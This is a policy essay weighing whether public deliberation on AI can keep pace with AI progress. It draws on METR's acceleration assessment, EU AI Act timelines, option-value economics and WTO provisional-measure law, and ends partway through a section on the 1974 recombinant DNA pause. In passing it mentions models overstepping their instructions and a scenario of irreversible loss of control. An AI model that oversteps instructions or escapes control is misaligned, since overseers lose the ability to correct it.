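If AI helps to build its successors, the doubling time may shrink while a panel is meeting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of that possibility. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic gave METR data on its training runs and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and a forecast for a future model. METR also interviewed Anthropic staff.

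METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. METR drew partly on an index that Anthropic compiles from benchmark scores, which shows progress about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause. The result also depends on models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

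Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say which findings rested on hidden material. But much of that material had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it into an overall assessment. Such confidentiality is a problem for public deliberation as well as for science. A citizens' assembly that wanted to know how long it had to decide would have to trust evaluators whose evidence the developer had withheld.

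METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 contains values on both sides of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so people can accept METR's numbers and disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it. Under the policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and when AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon reach that point. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has, as she writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

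In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Meanwhile, AI's share of Google's new code rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 75 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share of code written by AI is evidently a poor measure of how fast research moves.

The two reports could both be right, because they concern different companies. DeepMind's report is little reassurance to anyone who wants more time, since steady progress can still be very fast. The companies' evidence differs on whether the doubling time is getting shorter. A panel that lasts a few weeks can ignore that question, but a year-long assembly has to consider it.

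### How long deliberation takes

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has collected figures on several formats in which randomly selected citizens deliberate. Česnulaitytė gives these averages in the OECD's work on the subject:

| Format | People per panel | Days of meetings | First to last meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks |
| Citizens' jury or panel (all types) | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks |
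| Jury or panel meeting on consecutive days | 30 | 3.4 | Less than a week |
| Jury or panel meeting on separate days | 35 | 4.1 | 7 weeks |

Deliberative polls are quicker still. Organisers survey a few hundred people, bring them together to hear experts and talk in small groups, usually for a weekend, and then survey them again. The organisers learn how opinions shift with information, but the participants do not write joint recommendations.

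The average for citizens' assemblies rests on only six cases, all from Canada and Ireland and all on large subjects such as electoral reform and the constitution. Juries and panels are better documented. Česnulaitytė reports elsewhere in the same work that public authorities had used them 115 times.

Even the longest format, the assembly, sits for an average of only 19 days over 47 weeks, or about one day in 17. The OECD advises at least four full days in person for informed recommendations. *What does the standard say?*, from Involve, a British charity that runs such events, also sets a minimum of four days, or 30 hours, spread over several meetings with time for reflection between them, and treats six days as better. Members also have jobs and families, so an assembly that meets one weekend a month will take most of a year to do a few weeks' work.

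These figures also leave out what happens before the first meeting and after the last. Organisers first need a mandate, a budget, a random sample and a programme that both sides of the dispute consider fair. Afterwards an authority has to respond. Ireland's deliberation on abortion shows how much time these steps can add. Parliament voted to set up a citizens' assembly in July 2016, and it first met that October. Its members discussed abortion on five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, when they voted to recommend a change. A parliamentary committee then studied the recommendations until December, and the referendum followed in May 2018. The members' discussions took up about five of the 22 months. The 13 months after their vote were spent on writing up, parliamentary scrutiny and the referendum campaign.

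Authorities also take time to decide without public deliberation, so only the extra time should be attributed to deliberation. *Assessing Consensus* (1997), by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, compares two ways of making rules at the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency ordinarily drafts a rule itself and then invites comments. In negotiated rule-making, it first brings together representatives of affected interests, who try to agree on a draft. Coglianese found that negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about three years for ordinary ones. Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped devise negotiated rule-making, disputed which rules Coglianese had counted and how, and estimated that negotiation shortened the process by about a third.

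On either account, negotiation did not delay the rules. The evidence covers only a dozen finished rules, and the negotiators were professionals rather than ordinary citizens, who would have needed longer to learn the subject. Coglianese also found that opponents challenged half of the negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for the agency's important rules in general, which counts against the claim that people accept decisions they helped to make.

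Expert bodies can be slower than either. ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards, took four to five years to produce ISO/IEC 23894, their guidance on managing AI risks. It came out in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT, so its drafters had done nearly all their work before most people had used a large language model. The guidance remained fairly relevant because it describes how an organisation should identify and treat risks, and contains little about particular kinds of AI.

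### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is an example of slow lawmaking applied to a fast-changing technology. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021 after a public consultation in 2020. The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications. Because it classified AI systems by their uses, it had no separate duties for developers of models that could be used for almost anything.

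OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when the proposal was 19 months old. The member states agreed on their negotiating position a week later. They had already been discussing general-purpose systems but left the details of any duties to a later decision. In June 2023 the European Parliament added obligations for developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models that autumn, and the issue was among the last to be settled, in December 2023. The compromise requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission may adjust this figure, and the law also contains review clauses.

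The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a little over 39 months after the proposal, but most of it did not yet apply. In September 2024, independent experts began drafting a code of practice to explain how developers of general-purpose models could comply, with nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society. The experts missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 and finished on 10 July, three weeks before the developers' duties took effect.

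The rules for high-risk uses have taken longer. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would need to follow them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, which Parliament and the member states adopted in 2026 with fixed dates. The timetable is now:

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
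| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

An employer's duties when it uses AI to sort job applications will therefore take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The rules for general-purpose models came faster. Negotiators agreed on them about a year after ChatGPT appeared, and the rules began to apply 20 months later. This was partly luck, because a bill that legislators could amend was already going through Parliament. If ChatGPT had arrived a year after the Act passed, they would have had to start again.

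Very little of the delay came from public deliberation in Renn's sense. It came mostly from negotiations among officials and legislators, lobbying, and specialist committees' work on standards. A citizens' assembly could have met for a year during this process without delaying the law. So although the Act is good evidence for the pacing problem, it is rather weak evidence that consulting citizens delays governments.

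### Converting months into capability

Doubling times make it possible to express the length of a process as a change in measured capability. If the time horizon doubles every d months, then over T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

For a 12-month process with d = 3.6, the exponent is 12/3.6, or about 3.3, and 2^3.3 is about 10. The models in use when the process ends would have roughly ten times the time horizon of those in use when it began. The table applies the formula to some of the processes above, with METR's older doubling time for comparison.

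| Process | Length | Growth if d = 3.6 months | Growth if d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury, first to last meeting | 5 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Citizens' assembly, first to last meeting | 47 weeks | 8 times | 2.9 times |
| A process of exactly one year | 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Irish abortion process, from parliamentary vote to referendum | 22 months | 69 times | 9 times |
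| Ordinary US environmental rule | 36 months | 1,000 times | 35 times |

The older figure is the right one for the AI Act because METR estimated it from models of that period. At that rate, the time horizon would have grown about fiftyfold in the 39 months between the Act's proposal and its entry into force.

Because d is in the exponent, a small error in it matters more the longer the process lasts. If the true doubling time were 10 percent shorter or longer than 3.6 months, growth over a year would be between 8-fold and 13-fold, which would hardly change anyone's plans. The dispute over acceleration matters so much to a long assembly because halving d would square the growth factor, turning a tenfold change in a year into a hundredfold one.

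The formula is most useful for processes of up to about a year, and the bottom of the table is not a forecast. A thousandfold increase on a 40-hour task would be about 20 years of one person's work, and few jobs of that length resemble anything METR has tested. In a research note, METR (2026) calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". The tasks in METR's earlier set are all self-contained, whereas most months-long projects require people to work together.

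### Why a tenfold change is not a tenfold risk

A tenfold longer time horizon does not mean a tenfold gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

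Risk follows the horizon even less closely. Suppose that breaking into a hospital's network would take a skilled attacker 20 hours. If the horizon of the available models grows fivefold, from one hour to five, the risk to the hospital changes little because an attack would still usually fail. But a doubling from 15 hours to 30 would make an attack more likely to succeed than fail. The risk also depends on who can use the model, whether it tends to overstep its instructions, and how fast the hospital repairs its systems. If defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws first, the risk could fall while the horizon rises.

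The formula also has no term for people's values, which may stay the same while the horizon grows tenfold, so how long an answer lasts depends on the question.

### Which answers go stale

People who advise governments on AI already face this problem. The experts behind the International AI Safety Report found an annual report too slow and began publishing updates in between. Their Transformer article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models were a recent development with uncertain implications when the first report appeared, but millions of people were using them every day by the first update.

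Some parts of the 2021 proposal for the AI Act also aged better than others. Its ban on social scoring rested on a view about how authorities may treat people, so the release of ChatGPT was no reason to drop it, and the final law broadened it. But the proposal also omitted general-purpose models, based on a guess about which kinds of AI would matter, and within two years that looked like a mistake.

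Before spending a year on a question, organisers could ask whether a reasonable person would answer it differently if the models had ten times their present horizon. The lifetimes below are rough judgments based on this test.

| Question | What would overturn the answer | Likely life of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this model safe enough to release? | A new version, or a new test result | Weeks or months |
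| Does a model's help to defenders outweigh its help to attackers? | A jump in either ability | Months |
| How much computing power in training should trigger extra duties? | Better training methods, or more computing when the model answers | A year or two |
| Who should check a developer's safety evidence, and who may see it? | A failure or scandal involving those who check | Several years |
| Who should pay when an AI system harms an outsider? | A change in who controls such systems | Many years |
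| Which decisions about a person must a human make? | A change in public attitudes | Many years |

A five-week jury could answer the first two questions only if someone had arranged it in advance, and its answers might be out of date by the next release. An assembly of average length has time to answer the last three. The question about computing power falls between these two groups and is better divided between citizens and specialists. Citizens can say how cautious the law should be about models whose abilities are untested, and specialists can work out the computing power figure that puts this into effect, updating it as often as they need to.

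## When waiting for deliberation is worth its cost

If a citizens' assembly needs a year to answer a question about an AI system, an authority has to decide whether people may use the system during that year. Permitting use risks harm the assembly would have wanted to prevent, while restricting it may withhold benefits the assembly would have approved. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly for land and pollution, and more recently for AI.

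### The value of keeping an option open

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the road would bring a net gain of 10 if people care little about the forest and a net loss of 8 if they care a lot, and that the two cases are equally likely. The average is a gain of 1, so a planner who must decide today should build. But suppose the planner can instead wait a year and find out how much people care, giving up a year's use of the road, worth 1. The planner then builds only if people care little, for a gain of 9, and otherwise leaves the forest alone. The average gain is now 4.5, so waiting is better.

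Economists call the advantage of learning before an irreversible commitment quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the same year as Henry. As the OECD explains, quasi-option value requires an uncertain outcome, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more before taking it. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, this irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

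In the forest example, the planner is sure of the road's engineering but uncertain about what people value. Option value can therefore apply to ambiguous risks as well as uncertain ones. An assembly may produce no new facts about a model, but it can show what people would choose after hearing the evidence and one another. That knowledge is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. If the authority intends to permit the model whatever the assembly recommends, restricting it in the meantime has drawbacks and no benefit.

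### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

So far the argument favours restriction, because the forest cannot be restored while the road can always be built later. But a restriction can also be hard to undo. Pindyck (2001) shows in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* that these two kinds of irreversibility have opposite effects on when to act. Permanent damage from pollution is a reason to act early, because later action cannot reverse it. If firms must scrap machinery to comply with a policy, though, repealing it will not recover their losses, which is a reason to wait until the policy is clearly needed.

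Pindyck's numerical example shows how close the choice between acting now and waiting can be. A policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting the policy immediately by $0.5 billion, but waiting ten years and adopting it only if the damage proves high is better by a further $87 million. If the pollutant disappears from the environment at 1 percent a year instead of 2, the harm is harder to reverse, and acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the rate stays at 2 percent but the government could recover 90 percent of the policy's cost by reversing it.

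The last variation matters most for deliberation. Making a policy easier to reverse strengthened the case for adopting it early, even though the damage it would prevent was no greater. People who want an AI system restricted before the public has deliberated therefore have a reason to make the restriction easy to lift. People who fear overregulation also have less reason to oppose a restriction if they are confident it will end.

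### What models of AI adoption conclude

Waiting is useful only if someone learns something in the meantime, and economists who model AI adoption disagree about where that learning comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about the risk only through the passage of time. In their model, each sector chooses when to replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster but may prove disastrous. Their numerical example assumes a 20 percent chance of an eventual disaster, with an average wait of 20 years if one is coming. The annual damage in an affected sector is one to five times what the sector would produce at the technology's current quality, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, so the best policy is to adopt slowly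 at first and then faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves at 3.8 percent.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a more promising technology should spread more slowly. First, they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Second, if growth will be fast for a long time, a short delay gives up only a small part of the total benefit. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, so it depends on a judgment about how bad the harm could be. Firms in the model also adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set sector by sector would correct this. A government that lacks the information for such taxes could still help by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks small.

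These results concern decades, and one year makes little difference. Under the model's formula for updating beliefs, a year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance from 20 percent to about 19. An assembly that met for a year and relied on events to inform it would finish with roughly the same estimate it started with. Its evidence would have to come from tests or from the members' own discussion.

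Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover harms by using AI. Suppose a system provides a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 4 in each period. The expected loss in the first period is 0.2. But if full use in that period reveals whether the system is harmful, and people can then abandon it, they have a 70 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second period. The expected total gain is 0.5, so people should adopt the system to learn about it even if they expect a loss in the first period. If they cannot abandon it, adoption has an expected total loss of 0.4.

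Gans finds that irreversible adoption makes optimists more cautious, while pessimists may still gain from trying the technology on a small scale. If researchers can find the harm in a laboratory, nobody needs to adopt the technology to learn about that harm, and optimists should delay an irreversible step until the results arrive. Laboratory evidence is less useful for some questions. In Gans's example from education, generative AI may discourage students by making assessment harder but may also give them new ways to learn, and a short trial would not show which effect is larger. By the same reasoning, restricting a model that can break into computers for a year could be informative, because testers can measure that ability without customers (although the incidents of 2026 show that testing can itself cause harm). Restricting AI companions for a year, however, would leave an assembly with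 few users to hear from.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in a model where a firm scales up a technology that it cannot scale back, and evidence arrives both as the scale increases and as time passes. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society does if the technology succeeds or suffer less if it fails. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. It is the only policy with this result that the regulator would always have reason to keep following, even without committing to it in advance. This makes it attractive as an interim restriction, because the usual fear is that officials will promise to relax a rule and later decline to.

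*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reaches a related conclusion for cases where developers and regulators hold different beliefs about risk. A tax on expected harm works poorly because the regulator cannot observe each developer's beliefs. The regulator should instead either allow immediate release or require a limited trial and use its results to approve or withdraw the system.

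All these models assume a single regulator who has already settled how bad each outcome would be. They allow for ignorance, and for firms whose interests or beliefs differ from the regulator's, but not for a society that disagrees about what counts as a loss. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge this at the end of their paper, where they leave it to democratic deliberation to decide where the limits should be and who should set them. So an authority cannot use a speed limit to avoid deliberation, though it might use one while deliberation continues.

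### A simple illustration

A simple model can include the public's judgment in the calculation. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has estimated these quantities for a real AI system. In the model, an authority must either permit or restrict some use of AI until a public deliberation ends, and then follows the public's conclusion.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
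| p | Chance that deliberation would favour restriction | 0.3 |
| h | Monthly rate at which permitted use causes an irreversible loss | 0.02 |
| L | Size of that loss | 100 |
| T | Months until deliberation ends and the authority acts | 12 |
| c | Monthly cost of a restriction that the public would not have wanted | 0.5 |
| s | Chance that such a restriction is never lifted | 0, then 0.1 |
| B | Further benefit lost if it is never lifted | 40 |

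If the authority permits the use, it makes a mistake only if the public would have chosen restriction, which has probability p. The mistake is costly only if the loss occurs before deliberation ends. A monthly rate of 2 percent does not add up to 24 percent over a year, because the loss can happen only once. The chance is 1 − e^(−hT), or about 21 percent. If the authority restricts the use, it makes a mistake if the public would have permitted it, which has probability 1 − p. Society then pays c for each month of deliberation and, with probability s, also loses B. The authority should restrict during deliberation if

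p(1 − e^(−hT))L > (1 − p)(cT + sB)

If an unwanted restriction is certain to end (s = 0), the left side is 0.3 × 0.213 × 100, or 6.4, and the right side is 0.7 × 6, or 4.2. The authority should therefore restrict, even though it thinks the public will probably decide to permit the use. If there is a one in ten chance that the restriction is never lifted (s = 0.1), the right side rises to 0.7 × (6 + 4), or 7.0, and the authority should permit. The break-even value of s is about 8 percent.

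This is the opposition Pindyck described between irreversible harm, here the loss L, and the irreversible part of the policy, here sB. The left side is the expected loss from deliberation's first failure, irrelevance, and sB is the expected loss from its second, paralysis. Even a modest chance of paralysis is enough here to reverse the decision, so expiry dates and similar devices that lower s can change whether a policy is worth adopting.

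The model also assumes, less obviously, that harm counts against permission only if the public would have chosen restriction. If the public would have accepted the risk, the model treats the harm as something people were willing to bear. Someone injured during the year might reasonably object that nobody had yet agreed to bear it. An authority that accepted this objection would give some weight to harm in the 70 percent of cases where the public would have accepted the risk, and would restrict more often.

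### How the length of deliberation changes the answer

Shorter deliberation reduces both sides of the inequality, because the harm has less time to occur and an unwanted restriction does less damage. But if s stays at 0.1, the chance of a permanent restriction adds 2.8 to the right side however short the deliberation is. The table shows the expected loss from each choice, with the other values kept from the example. T includes the time the authority takes to respond, so a five-week jury fits the first row only if the response is immediate.

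| Length of deliberation | Permit | Restrict, s = 0 | Restrict, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 0.7 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 6 months | 3.4 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 12 months | 6.4 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| 24 months | 11.4 | 8.4 | 11.2 |

If the restriction is certain to end, restricting is the better choice in every row, so faster deliberation does not change the decision, but it does make the decision less important. Cutting the deliberation from 12 months to three lowers the expected loss of restricting from 4.2 to 1.1. If the restriction may become permanent, permitting the use is the better choice at both lengths, and the same cut lowers its expected loss from 6.4 to 1.7. Either way, the cut removes most of the expected loss, provided that the participants still reach the conclusion they would have reached with more time. A hurried panel that often gets its own values wrong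 would add a loss that the formula omits.

With s = 0.1, a restriction is a poor choice during a five-week jury, because nearly all of its expected cost comes from the chance that it outlasts the jury. But s is probably lower for a restriction of a few weeks than for one of two years, since firms and officials have less time to build their plans around it. An authority should estimate s for the particular restriction instead of assuming that all interim rules are equally likely to persist.

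Very long deliberation weakens the case for restriction. The expected loss from permission cannot exceed pL, which is 30 here, while the loss from restriction rises by the same amount every month. Even with s = 0, permission becomes the better choice after about five years. By then the harm would probably have occurred if the use had been permitted, and the public has gone all that time without something it would probably have approved.

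### The assumptions that matter most

The result is sensitive to the monthly rate, h. If h is 0.005, the expected loss from a year of permission falls to 1.7, and the authority should permit even with s = 0. If h is 0.1, the loss is 21, and restriction is better even if it has a 50 percent chance of becoming permanent. The rate may also change while people deliberate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an 18-month period in which AI comes to exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. (Li Gan is a different economist from Joshua Gans.) Using judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he sets the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 75 percent for the whole period if nobody slows development. The monthly rate rises from 0.0047 to 1.20, and a rate that stayed at 1.20 would mean about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within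 a month. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. But if danger rises anything like this steeply, a year of deliberation does little harm at the beginning of the period and could be disastrous near the end.

Gan also separates the danger of a capable model existing, which accumulates every month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which depends on how far developers go, not how fast. A pause in development removes only the second danger, and only while the pause lasts. In the illustration, h should therefore include only the harm that the restriction would prevent. The restriction prevents less if developers abroad continue or people keep using models that are already available. In the example with s = 0, it has to prevent about two thirds of the expected loss to be worth its cost.

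Time can also be useful beyond deliberation. In Gan's scenario, researchers use a delay to make later models safer, and a month of work at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later risk. Gan obtained that figure by fitting the model to a judgment that a regulated slowdown would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If the research is less than 57 percent as productive as this, no policy can keep the monthly risk below the limit he considers without delaying development by more than a year. The illustration leaves out this benefit, so it understates the case for restriction if safety researchers would use the time well.

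The monthly cost c is no easier to estimate. Gan (2026) points out in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, that slower development can hurt customers in two ways, by delaying both better models and the computing power that developers would have released after finishing their research. If that computing power could not have served customers anyway, the delay hurts them much less. Two analysts could therefore agree on how long a restriction lasts and still estimate c very differently.

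### When people disagree about the losses

In the illustration, everyone accepts the same L and B, but under ambiguity people disagree about both. They cannot settle that disagreement with the formula, but they can use it to check whether the disagreement affects the decision.

In this example, the hospital and the software company from the earlier dispute over a model that helps both attackers and defenders disagree only about L and B. The hospital sets L at 150 and B at 20, while the company sets L at 80 and B at 40.

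| | Permit | Restrict, s = 0.1 | Restrict, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's expected loss | 9.6 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Company's expected loss | 5.1 | 7.0 | 4.2 |

If the restriction has a one in ten chance of becoming permanent, the hospital wants to restrict and the company wants to permit. If the restriction is certain to end, both want to restrict, although neither has changed its mind about the model, because their disagreement about B no longer matters and their disagreement about L is too small to affect the choice. This partly fills the gap in Klinke and Renn's advice. People who cannot yet agree about a risk may still agree on an interim rule if each expects, by their own estimates, to lose less under it.

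Some disagreements are too large for this. A company that set L below about 66 would oppose even a restriction that was certain to end. Disagreements about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, can be larger still. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, and compares developing such AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. On that view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because people would also die during a delay. He concludes that the best strategy would often be to reach the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). In his online post of the paper, Bostrom acknowledges that he has set aside the aim of minimising existential risk. Someone who also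 counts all the people who might live in future could set L thousands of times higher, and would then want to restrict even if p were very small. The two sides could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same forecasts and formula.

The formula also adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them. Under a restriction, the company might lose 4 and the hospital might avoid a loss of 6. The net gain is 2, but the company could fairly ask why it should bear the loss. The formula also doesn't determine who chooses the numbers. An official who wants to permit a model can set p low and predict that any restriction would last forever, and an official who wants to restrict it can do the reverse. The authority could limit this by publishing its figures before it decides and inviting the affected groups to substitute their own. If the decision stays the same across all their figures,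 the authority can act on it while the deliberation continues. If it changes, the authority at least knows which figure the participants should discuss first.

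## Provisional precaution

An authority that restricts an AI system while the public deliberates must ensure that the restriction doesn't last longer than the deliberation. Under provisional precaution, the authority imposes a temporary restriction before the dispute is settled and accepts a duty to gather evidence and review the restriction. This approach has been litigated most in trade law, because exporting countries can challenge a government's ban on their products.

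### Temporary bans in trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have an agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which are rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. A government must normally base such a rule on a scientific assessment of the risk. Article 5.7 makes an exception for provisional measures. In a 1999 case, the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes until it stopped functioning in 2019, divided the article into four conditions:

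1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information available.
3. The government seeks the further information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

A government that fails any one of these requirements breaches the article. Japan, the defendant in the 1999 case, made exporters of fruit and nuts prove their quarantine treatment separately for every variety, so success with one kind of apple did not count for another. It lost because its studies did not examine whether varieties differ in ways that affect the treatment, and because it had not reviewed the rule within a reasonable period. Article 5.7 sets no deadline for this review, and what is reasonable depends on the measure and on how hard the missing information is to obtain. Japan had been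 under the duty to review for only about four years, but that was too long because it could have collected the information fairly easily.

Scientists' doubts are not enough to justify a provisional ban. Japan restricted imports of American apples because it feared they would bring in fire blight, a bacterial disease. In 2003 it defended the restrictions by arguing that two centuries of research had left some questions unresolved. The WTO Appellate Body answered that the test is whether the evidence is insufficient for an adequate assessment of the risk, not whether scientists are uncertain. Even a large body of evidence could be insufficient if the studies were unreliable, but the research on fire blight was good and indicated that the risk from apple fruit was negligible.

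A 2008 ruling on Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef gave cautious governments more room to act. The WTO Appellate Body repeated that controversy among scientists does not by itself make evidence insufficient, but it said a government may act provisionally on the view of qualified and respected scientists who question whether the evidence supports the usual conclusions about the risk. The government should be able to identify the gaps in the evidence and the steps it will take to fill them, although it need not promise results. In an emergency it may act on limited information, and judges should consider the emergency when deciding whether it did enough research afterwards.

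The 2008 ruling partly covers interpretative ambiguity, since it concerns qualified people who read the same evidence differently. Normative ambiguity falls outside Article 5.7, because no evidence is missing and no study will end the restriction. An authority could still adapt the article's structure by replacing the list of gaps in the evidence with the question of values it wants answered, who will answer it, and by when.

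The burden of proof falls first on the country challenging a ban, which must present a credible case that the ban lacks scientific support. It then shifts to the government that imposed the ban. In the apple case, Japan had to show that its restrictions qualified as provisional. The law is less clear about what should happen when a government imposes a justified restriction and then neglects its duties, a question Lang (2008) takes up. On the Appellate Body's reading of the four conditions, the restriction becomes unlawful even if the danger is as great as before, so the public loses protection because officials were idle. But if the restriction stayed lawful, officials who wanted to keep it would have little reason to do the research.

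### The European Commission's criteria

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out how the EU's executive intends to use precaution. Before invoking it, officials must identify a potentially dangerous effect, evaluate the available science as fully as they can, and find that the risk is still too uncertain to determine. They may consider the views of a minority of scientists if those scientists are credible. They may also decide to do nothing, or only to fund research or warn the public. If they do act, the measure should meet six criteria, which the table applies to a model that is good at breaking into computers. These applications are only illustrations, because the Commission was writing about health and the environment.

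| Criterion | What it could mean for the model |
|---|---|
| Proportionate to the chosen level of protection | Block the hacking functions before considering a ban on the whole model |
| Non-discriminatory | Apply the same rule to domestic and foreign developers |
| Consistent with earlier measures | Treat it like other tools that help both attackers and defenders |
| Based on the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting | Count the attacks that defenders would have prevented with it |
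| Open to review as the science develops | Repeat the tests when safeguards improve |
| Clear about who must produce the evidence | Make the developer pay for tests that outsiders design |

The last criterion assigns the burden of proof. EU law already treats medicines, pesticides and food additives as dangerous until their makers show otherwise. For most other products, users or authorities have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission allows officials to shift the burden to the producer in a particular case, but not as a general rule. A good argument for shifting it with frontier AI is that the developer has the model, the test results and the engineers. But nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so an authority that shifts the burden has to specify which tests would be enough.

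The Commission's rule for ending a restriction is the weakest part of the scheme. A restriction continues as long as the evidence is inadequate and society considers the risk too high. Its length depends on scientific progress rather than a date, although officials may not use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse long delays. It can end when research fills the gap in the evidence or when society decides to accept the risk despite the gap. Only such a decision would end a dispute about values. The Commission calls the choice of an acceptable risk "eminently political" but does not say who should reopen that choice or when.

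Critics find the whole principle too vague. Majone (2002) complains that it lacks clear definitions and sound logical foundations, and notes that the Commission itself admits governments could use it as disguised protectionism. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015) reports that the principle still has no universally accepted definition, though most experts agree that precaution does not by itself require a ban or a reversed burden of proof. Much of this vagueness matters less for a single restriction, because the authority can specify the trigger, the evidence and the ending in the order.

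### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that a laboratory might create a new disease. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put DNA from cancer-causing and other animal viruses into bacteria. The pause was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading.

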